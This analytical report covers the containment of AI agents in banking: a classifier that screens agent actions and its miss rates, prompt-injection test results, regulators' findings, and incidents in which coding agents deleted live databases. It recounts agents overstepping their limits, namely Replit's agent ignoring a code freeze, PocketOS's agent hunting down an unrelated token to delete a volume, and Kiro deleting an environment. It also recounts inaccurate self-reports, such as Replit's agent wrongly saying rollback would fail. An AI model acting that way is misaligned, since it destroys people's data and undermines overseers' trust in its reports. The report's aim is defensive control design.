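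With 84% fewer requests, a programmer who used to see 100 a day would see 16. If the sandbox removed only harmless requests, bad ones would be about six times as common among those left, which should make them easier to notice because people tend to miss rare targets. But the 84% measures only the drop in interruptions. To show that the sandbox also reduced harm, Anthropic would need to compare what went wrong before and after.

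A bank should expect a smaller reduction in approval requests for the payments agent. The agent can read invoices and match orders inside a sandbox without anyone's permission, but a payment has to leave the sandbox to take effect. Anthropic describes the same limitation in coding, where each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Separation therefore removes the least important approvals, but the bank still needs another way to decide which payments to approve.

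### A classifier in place of the person

For the remaining actions, Anthropic built auto mode, which replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode is a working example of a runtime check, but it uses a model's judgement, while Singapore's design relies more on written rules.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can review them later through version control, a system that records each change to the code.
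2. A fast first stage examines everything else and gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

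The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. This is a good design because the agent's explanations can't influence the classifier's decision, and hidden text in a document can't reach it directly. However, the classifier often can't trace where a value came from. If a clerk asked the payments agent to pay the cleaning company's invoice, a classifier like this would receive a request to pay and a matching $8,400 payment. It would probably approve the payment unless it could also compare the account with the supplier record.

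Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| Stages used | Ordinary actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

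The second stage makes the system far less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The actual rate may also be higher than 17%, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which excludes unauthorised actions that nobody noticed.

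A bank might reasonably choose a different balance. If these rates carried over to 10,000 payments a month, the first stage alone would wrongly hold 850, and a clerk spending three minutes on each would need 42.5 hours to review them. Both stages together would wrongly hold 40, which would take two hours. With two bad payments a month of $8,400 each, using the first stage alone would prevent about $1,750 of additional losses, assuming the clerk caught every bad payment that was held. That would roughly cover the extra review if a clerk's time costs $43 an hour. If the typical bad payment were $80,000, the first stage alone would save far more than the extra review cost.

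In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The manager who told the payments agent to clear the backlog without mentioning the matching rule created the same ambiguity. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A bank can avoid much of the problem by defining consent as the existence of an entry in the payment system.

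### Whether the classifier does better than people

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

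This favours the classifier, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone about to change a live database might switch to manual approval, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they can't show how often an ordinary session causes harm. A randomised comparison would settle the question much better, and a bank could run one by randomly assigning low-value payments to one kind of check or the other.

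Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, including whether the agent was trying to send code to a public or private destination. The destination can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak, and it matters in the same way for payments.

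Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in tests that Anthropic commissioned. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the protection switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. An automatic reviewer from OpenAI had a clearer effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted to the newer systems might do better.

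Denial rates can also mislead. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks, and the classifier has since denied something in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the false-alarm rate were 0.4% and a typical session contained 26 checked actions, all harmless, about 10% of sessions would still include a denial.

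Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. It has nevertheless published unflattering figures, such as the 17% miss rate, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A larger problem for banks is that the figures come from programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit. On a payments desk, the share of harmful proposals and the harm each one does may be different, so the error rates are at best a rough guide.

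### What supervisors found inside firms

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation (pension) funds. In late 2025 it examined how a group of large firms of all three kinds were using AI. In a letter of 30 April 2026, APRA (2026) warned that governance, risk management, assurance and operational resilience were not keeping pace with AI adoption.

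The letter's most relevant finding, as quoted by Charltons Quantum, is that firms' systems for managing identity and access "have not yet adjusted to nonhuman actors such as AI agents". The letter also identified gaps in security testing, delays in fixing known weaknesses, and growing use of AI tools outside approved controls.

An identity system built for employees could fail with agents. A bank typically opens an employee's account when they join, changes it when they move to another job and closes it when they leave. Managers periodically confirm that their staff still need the access they have. With an agent, there is no resignation to prompt the bank to close the account, and the project that created the agent may end without anyone telling the people who manage accounts. The payments agent's credential could then stay valid long after the bank had replaced the agent. Agents that staff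 use outside approved controls are even harder to manage, because the bank can't restrict or withdraw a credential it doesn't know about.

APRA also found that AI-assisted programming was straining controls on software changes. Those controls support environment separation by limiting what reaches live systems. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If the same people review them in the same hours, they have about 20% less time for each change.

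APRA's findings deserve more weight than a survey answer because a supervisor can ask to see the access list instead of accepting a manager's description. But APRA chose the firms, and they were all large. It did not give the share of firms with each weakness, so a bank can't use the letter to judge whether its controls are worse than average. Firms seem to accept that descriptions aren't enough. At a roundtable held by APRA and ASIC, Australia's regulator of markets and financial services, participants spoke of an urgent need to match awareness with practical testing and measurable results.

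In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test their systems with the regulator's help. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three main subjects: the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA is explaining how its existing rules apply and does not plan to write new ones for AI.

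O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported the regulator's position that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Firms can use examples of good and poor practice to see what a supervisor would praise or criticise, but not to judge how common either is. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of firms the FCA examined, and the failings may not have involved agents.

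*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes the more specific expectations that the FCA set out in November. A firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and what controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a vendor supplies the agent. The expectation that firms can show this in real time matters most for containment, because an annual review can't meet it.

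The FCA also wants firms to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. A bank needs to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent. If a customer gives the agent their password, the bank has the same problem as with a borrowed clerk's login, except that it doesn't control the agent and can't issue the agent a separate credential unless the customer cooperates.

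### Whether human review can keep pace

At Bank of England roundtables in early 2026, firms questioned whether human review could keep pace with AI agents. In a September review of several firms, the FCA raised a similar question about cyber resilience. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA asked firms to consider where bottlenecks would form in checking and fixing software flaws if AI models found more of them, and found them faster.

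Firms have a financial interest in this argument because reviewers cost money, but whether they are right depends mostly on the agent. The payments agent proposes about one payment a minute, and a proper check takes three minutes, so three clerks could review everything. An agent that took ten actions a second would need 1,800 people working at once. The bank would then have to rely on limits and runtime checks for nearly everything, and reserve people for the few actions it could hold for review.

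The roundtables show what firms worry about, but they don't measure how well reviewers perform. A firm that says its staff can't keep up may have measured a growing review queue or may only expect one. The length of the queue and the share of planted errors that staff catch at different speeds would be more informative than firms' complaints or reassurances.

### What firms report in surveys

Estimates of how many financial firms use agents depend heavily on what counts as use. The Bank of England and the FCA's third survey of UK firms, published in November 2024, covered AI in general. It found that 75% of firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, according to the law firm BCLP. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run, accounted for 17% of use cases. Most uses had low materiality, meaning that a failure would do the firm limited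 harm. The survey is now old for such a fast-moving subject, and it counted use cases without weighting them by money, so a payments agent handling $40 million a month would count the same as a tool that summarises meetings.

According to CIO Dive, a June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That implies about 58% of financial firms have an agent with some autonomy. The Alliance is a nonprofit whose corporate members include security companies.

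The 58% figure is hard to interpret because "autonomy" can mean many things. An agent that sorts incoming email without asking and one that releases payments without asking both have some autonomy, but a bank needs very different controls for each.

Surveys from security vendors are even weaker evidence. The vendor often sells a remedy for the problem its survey finds, and it chooses the questions and which results to publish. It may also recruit respondents from its own customers or from attendees at AI security events, whose firms are more likely than average to have agents. If firms with agents were twice as likely to respond as firms without them, the survey would show 62% adoption when the true rate was 45%.

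Survey respondents may not know the answer either. A head of security can report in good faith that the firm restricts its agents' access without knowing that a programmer gave one of them an administrator's password last month. Answers about incidents can also mislead, because firms that monitor their agents closely will find more incidents and can look less safe than firms that don't monitor them at all.

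Adoption figures are of little use for judging containment. It would be more useful to ask questions that someone could answer by checking the firm's systems: whether each agent has its own credential, whether that credential can release a payment without a second person's approval, and who can change the limit. A survey could ask for the date the firm last tested each of these, and a supervisor could then check a random sample of the answers.

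## Incidents in which agents had too much access

The three best-documented cases of agents misusing their access come from software companies: Replit in July 2025, Amazon in December 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. No bank, broker or insurer seems to have had a widely reported case of its own agent deleting live data or moving money without authority, although US banks have found customers' agents inside accounts. The software cases are still useful to banks because they involved things banks also have, such as credentials, test systems and rules about who approves a change.

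### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted the data in a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, had declared the freeze and was using Replit for what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment. The agent was working in a development environment but could also reach the live database.

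Replit did not automatically separate development and live databases, and nothing in the software enforced the freeze. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as later saying it had "violated explicit instructions", but those instructions could not block the deletion.

Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature that says it covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, its wrong advice could have made a temporary loss permanent. A bank's recovery plan therefore shouldn't depend on advice from the agent that caused the damage.

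Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation. The company began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

A bank can make its own freezes more reliable than Lemkin's. If it suspends supplier payments while it moves to a new accounting system, it should disable the payments agent's credential for those days instead of telling the agent to wait.

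### Amazon's Kiro and a misconfigured role

Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. That December, its engineers let Kiro resolve a problem in a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report cited by The Standard. This interrupted Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

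Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Amazon replied that Kiro, the tool involved, asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro did ask, only the engineer who had given it the job had to approve.

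In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, "not AI". It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A senior AWS employee quoted in Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* described this outage and another involving a different AI assistant as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. It had earlier told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as affecting AWS.

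Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the settings, and the unnamed employees may have had their own reasons to blame the agent. But both sides agree that the permissions were too broad, so a bank can learn from the case without deciding who is right.

Amazon's comparison with other tools leaves out how likely someone is to use an excessive permission. An experienced engineer who could delete a live environment would seldom do it to fix a fault, so the permission might do no harm for years. The same permission is more dangerous when given to an agent that treats deletion as one more way to finish the job. A bank therefore can't assume that permissions that were safe for a clerk will be safe for an agent using the clerk's login.

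AWS responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In March 2026 Amazon's retail business also had outages and called a large group of engineers to a meeting about them. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Amazon says that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

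Both responses add a human reviewer. That may help, but participants in the coding experiment in section 4 fixed only 39% of the hidden faults in an agent's work. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked Kiro's deletion even without a reviewer.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in a tool called Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

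The agent searched for a credential that would let it do this and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, so a single request deleted the live database. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody could have noticed the problem and reached a kill switch that quickly.

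Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He writes that the agent broke explicit safety rules in its instructions, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could delete live data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind.

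The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, tried creating a Railway token and found that even the narrowest kind allowed any action within one environment. If PocketOS needed to change domains on its live system, a token of that kind could also have deleted the live database. The Daily WTF says PocketOS neglected a basic precaution by not storing the token where the agent couldn't read it. But only a token limited to domains would have been safe to leave within the agent's reach, and Railway didn't offer one.

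Cursor's approval settings are also in dispute. The Daily WTF points out that Cursor asks a person to approve each action an agent takes through an outside company's connector, unless the user has exempted it, and criticises PocketOS for turning such protections off. But the agent sent its request straight to an older part of Railway's system instead of using Railway's connector, so this setting might not have made a difference.

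Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the older route deleted the volume immediately. It also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them look unavailable to PocketOS. In effect, one credential could remove both the data and its backups. Section 2 recommends keeping backups in a separate account to avoid this weakness.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told ABC News the company restored the data 30 minutes after connecting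 with Crane. The restoration came more than 30 hours after the deletion, so PocketOS lost far more time getting the right person's attention than waiting for the repair.

Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, however they are requested, and delays deleting the backups too. This is a good fix because it doesn't require Railway to know whether a request came from a person or an agent.

A bank could apply a similar two-day delay to the first payment to any new or changed account. With 100 such payments a month, averaging $4,000 each, only about $27,000 would be waiting at any time. But the delay helps only if someone notices the error in that time, so the bank should tell the supplier about the change immediately, using the contact details already on file.

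### An agent's explanation of its own mistake

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a language model asked for an explanation produces plausible text from the material it has been given, which in this case included the rules. The list therefore doesn't show why the agent deleted the volume or whether it understood the rules at the time.

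Replit's agent shows how unreliable these explanations can be. It claimed to have destroyed "months of work", which seems inconsistent with a 12-day experiment, and it was wrong about the rollback. An investigator at a bank should rely on records from the systems that the agent used. For instance, Railway's record of the request can show which token the agent used and what it deleted.

### The control that would have stopped each deletion

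The table covers each control separately. The verdicts are interpretations, and in practice they would depend on how well each company set up the control.

| Incident | Narrower permissions | Approval by a second person | 48-hour delay before deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, if the agent couldn't change live data | Yes, if the person recognised the live database | The data would have been easier to recover |
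| Amazon | Yes, if the role couldn't delete the environment | Yes, if the person questioned the plan | Perhaps not, if the service had still gone offline |
| PocketOS | Yes, but Railway offered no token limited to domains | Yes, if the request had waited for approval | Yes, the database could have been restored at once |

Narrower permissions would have worked in all three cases, and they don't depend on a person noticing anything, which is fairly strong support for starting with them. However, narrowing permissions is harder than it looks in hindsight. PocketOS's agent should not have had access to a token for web domains, but before the incident the company would have had to find that token among all the files the agent could read and realise what the token could do.

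A bank can search for such credentials before an agent finds them, using software to scan the agent's files for anything that looks like a password or token. Staff can then check what each one allows. They need to test it as well as read its description. PocketOS knew what its token was for but not what else it could do.

The three cases also make recovery look easier than it would be in payments. All three companies restored what the agent had deleted, but a bank can't restore money from a backup after a criminal has withdrawn it.

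### Customers' agents inside bank accounts

The closest case at financial firms involves agents that the firms didn't choose. Mills (2026), in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts*, reported that major US banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. CBS News also reported the discovery in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*.

The customers typically asked an agent to do something for them and gave it their username and password, which most banks forbid. The agent could then do whatever the customer could do online, including moving money if the account allowed it. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, some agents contacted call centres or appeared to take actions that their users had not requested.

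The missing control was a separate credential for the agent, as with a borrowed clerk's login. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions also calls for caution, because the bank sees what happens in the account but not what the customer typed to the agent. Mills's sources admitted that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

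Mills reported no specific losses. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances but not make payments. Banks already offer similar access to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access would prevent unauthorised payments, but an agent that follows hidden instructions could still leak the account details it reads.

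### Bank outages that did not involve a runaway agent

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the week of 16 November 2026. Rushed security repairs are a better-supported explanation than rogue AI, which some headlines blamed. On this account, AI models had found so many security flaws that banks were rushing to fix them, and some of the fixes broke other things. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) attributes this explanation to a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed rapid security repairs and assured customers that their money was safe.

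These outages are poor evidence about agents' permissions, because no report shows that an agent used access it shouldn't have had. They are more relevant to the other controls. One software executive told Forlini that the person approving a repair sees a recommendation but not the systems the repair will affect. A security specialist at the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. A bank that skips those tests can miss a faulty repair even if it has a test environment.

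### Tighter controls at US banks

Experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and gained access to systems at Hugging Face and other organisations. Engineers may therefore be wrong when they believe an environment is isolated.

Several US banks responded by setting up teams to examine their own systems. According to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), large and mid-sized banks are restricting their agents' credentials, separating agents from critical systems and isolating test environments from daily operations. Some are also putting passwords out of agents' reach and limiting how long an agent can keep working. The password restriction would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

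Reuters relied on unnamed sources, some of whom described only what a few banks were doing, so its report can't show how common these measures are. It does suggest that some banks were not satisfied with their earlier controls. This fits the Australian supervisor's finding in April that firms had not adapted their identity and access management systems to agents.

One source said that banks were also planning how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. A kill switch is of little use if the bank can't manage without the agent. The payments agent handles about 480 invoices a day. If a clerk needs ten minutes to process one by hand, the bank would need ten clerks to keep up while the agent was off. A bank that has moved those clerks to other jobs would be under pressure to leave the agent running even if it was behaving suspiciously. To avoid this, the bank could decide in advance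 which payments can wait and train enough people to handle the rest.

### Why so few cases are public

Perhaps few financial firms have given agents enough power to cause a serious incident. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey in section 5, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, so a lack of agents is an unlikely explanation. But many of those agents may do work where mistakes are easy to catch. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes agents doing back-office work, with restrictions, at the banks BNY and DBS. At BNY, for example, an agent can read a fund manager's email about a transfer that hasn't settled and pull the records. If it pulls the wrong ones, a person can notice before any money moves.

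Banks' existing controls may also be preventing incidents. Banks had access limits, dual authorisation and separate test systems long before they had agents, while a small company like PocketOS may have none of these. But a bank with weak controls could also have avoided incidents through luck.

The third explanation is that firms often have no duty to tell the public. Banks generally report serious computer incidents to their supervisors in confidence, and listed companies usually have to disclose an event only if it matters to investors. A mistaken payment of $80,000 would not matter to investors in a large bank. The software cases became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about them online and Amazon employees talked to a newspaper, but a bank employee who did the same could lose their job.

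All three explanations are probably partly right, but the public record can't show how much each contributes. Many incidents seem to stay private. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating far more cases than the public has heard about. Because that count covers security incidents in general, it can't be used to estimate how often agents at banks exceed their access.

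Estimating how often such failures happen requires knowing how many incidents occurred, how many agents were running and how much they did. Case reports cover only some of the incidents, probably the more dramatic ones. The count also depends on how companies classify causes. Amazon described the Kiro interruption as user error, and if a database records it that way, a search for AI incidents may miss it.

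A bank's own clean record is also limited evidence of safety. If the payments agent makes 120,000 proposals in a year without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the average rate is still about three incidents a year. The bank would need a few more years without an incident to rule out an average of even one a year, and by then it would probably have changed the model.

Case reports also leave out failures that controls prevented. If PocketOS's token had been limited to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, the agent might have tried something else, and Crane would have had no reason to write about it. A bank can count such refusals in its logs. If the agent tries to edit supplier records 30 times in a year and the payment system refuses each time, the bank learns that the agent tries to exceed its task and that this permission is stopping it. If there are no refusals,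 the credential test from section 3 can show whether the permission and the log are working.

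## Vendor due diligence and the breaches that passed through it

A bank can count refusals in its own logs, but it relies on vendor due diligence to check the company that sold it the agent, because it can't read that company's logs. In three breaches since August 2025, attackers reached companies' data through a supplier or an outside AI tool. The usual checks would have exposed only part of the weakness.

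The payments agent depends on at least four companies, although the bank has signed a contract with only one of them.

| Company | What it does for the agent | The bank's contract with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Runs the agent and stores its credentials | Direct |
| AI laboratory | Supplies the model and receives invoice text | Through the vendor |
| Cloud host | Stores the vendor's data and runs its software | Through the vendor |
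| Connector maker | Supplies the software that links the agent to the mailbox | Often none |

Connectors are the easiest to overlook. ZioSec, which sells security testing for agents, points out in its *Response to Consultation* to the FSB that connectors often come from public registries, update outside the bank's change-approval process, and run with the agent's privileges. A malicious connector can therefore do whatever the agent can, without having to trick the model.

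### The questionnaire

Due diligence usually starts with the bank sending the vendor a questionnaire, often a few hundred questions from a standard industry set. Nearly every vendor will answer yes to "Do you encrypt customers' credentials?" The bank learns more by asking which employees and systems can decrypt its payment token, and when the vendor last replaced it. The vendor could still lie, but it would have to invent something specific, and the bank can check the replacement date against its own login records.

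How closely a bank checks a vendor should depend on what the product can do rather than how advanced its AI is. In a framework for its examiners, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

Vendors often give incomplete answers to due diligence questions. The Financial Stability Board's June draft says some international banks respond by asking for an indemnity, getting an outside attestation or running their own tests. These responses are not equally good, because an indemnity is limited by what the vendor can pay. The hijacked agent in section 2 could send $24 million in ten minutes, and a start-up with $5 million could cover only about a fifth of that. A test costs less and may find the fault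 before any money is sent.

### What a SOC 2 report attests

Most software vendors will also provide a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

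The vendor decides which system the report describes. If it launched the payments agent in June, a report for the year to 31 March covers its older invoicing product and not the agent. A bank that reads the report in December is also seeing evidence at least eight months old. Vendors sometimes cover the months since the report with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor gives no opinion on it.

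Many audit reports leave out the cloud host's controls and list only what the vendor assumes the host does. The bank then needs separate reports from the host and the AI laboratory. Reports may also list controls that customers have to operate, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. If the bank doesn't operate these controls, even a clean auditor's opinion doesn't apply to its situation.

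Auditors test samples, too. Suppose the vendor released 500 software changes in the period and skipped the review on ten of them. An auditor who examines 25 changes at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. Auditors also test the controls the vendor describes. If none of those controls deals with prompt injection, a clean report doesn't show whether hidden text can hijack the agent.

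All this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous author, "DeepDelver", accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing compliance audits, of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and of writing auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. DeepDelver also alleged that the audit firms most of Delve's customers used approved the results without real scrutiny.

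Delve disputed this and called the post misleading. It said that only independent, licensed auditors issue reports, not Delve itself, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said it gives customers templates for documenting their processes, as other compliance companies do, not ready-made evidence.

Whoever is right in that dispute, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor for any SOC 2 report, so the bank should check the auditor as well as the opinion. It can look up the accounting firm's licence and latest peer review, and phone the firm to confirm that it issued the report. It can also compare the system description with the product it is buying, which takes perhaps an hour. If the description would fit any software company, the bank has good reason to ask for the underlying test results.

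### Contract, subcontractors and exit

The contract gives the bank rights that a questionnaire doesn't. The FSB's draft lists rights to monitor, audit, get information and terminate, along with terms on data security and where the data will be processed, and plans for interruptions. For the payments agent, the bank would also want prompt notice of any breach, notice before the vendor changes the model or adds a subcontractor, and a ban on training models with its invoices.

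A contractual right to terminate does not cut off a vendor's access during an overnight incident. To do that, the bank has to cancel the vendor's access token in its own payment system. Practising this before the contract starts is worthwhile, because the vendor may turn out to hold several tokens.

Subcontractors are harder to control because the bank has no direct rights against them unless the vendor's contracts with them grant it those rights. An AI laboratory with thousands of business customers is unlikely to let every bank those customers serve inspect its offices. The FSB's draft suggests pooled audits, in which several firms share one inspection, which seem a more realistic way to examine a large supplier.

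The exit plan covers what the bank does if the vendor fails or has to be dropped. The bank can switch to another vendor or go back to processing invoices by hand, which would take the ten clerks calculated in section 6. Switching may not help when the AI model itself is down, since a second vendor that rents the same laboratory's model will be down too. GFMA (2026), a comment from a trade association for large banks and other capital-markets firms, adds that AI providers' safety controls and audit logs are often proprietary. A bank that switches would therefore have to rebuild its monitoring as well as its connections. The old vendor may also still have invoices and working tokens, so the exit plan should include cancelling the tokens and having the invoices deleted.

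### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms. A firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, assess a supplier before signing, and include certain terms in the contract. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the firm also needs full rights of access and audit, conditions on subcontracting, and a tested exit strategy. These stricter duties almost certainly apply to an agent that executes customers' payments, but may well not apply to one that pays the bank's cleaners.

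DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. The supervisors named the first 19 in November 2025, including the large cloud companies.

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the four companies came under financial oversight on 13 July. According to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026), the Treasury added those five firms in November, bringing the total to nine. The regulators are still working out who pays for this oversight, and *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

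Regulated firms stay responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning even when a supplier is designated, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Both regimes also cover suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. For the payments agent, that might include the cloud host but not the small company that stores the payment token, which is probably less secure.

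Practice 12 of the FSB's voluntary list, which became final in October, covers much of what DORA requires. The June draft has a sensible fallback for a firm that can't get enough information. The firm can test more before deployment, start with low-risk uses, and require stricter approval for some actions. If these steps don't bring the risk within its limits, it may decide not to use the product.

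In the US, the OCC framework of 4 November 2026 covers agents, which the revised guidance on model risk leaves out. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. It isn't binding, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. It groups vendor risk with testing and internal audit under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls work, rather than under "control". This classification is right because vendor checks can't themselves stop a payment.

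### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had given Drift a token that connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to the code repositories of Drift's owner, Salesloft, according to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens.

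Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and then searched the data for passwords and keys. More than 700 organisations may have been exposed. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens. The victims included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which sell security products and so presumably have the expertise to vet a supplier. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them.

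Customers doing due diligence could have seen in their own Salesforce settings that Drift held tokens with broad access. A questionnaire sent to Salesloft that spring would not have revealed the intruders, because the company doesn't seem to have known about them.

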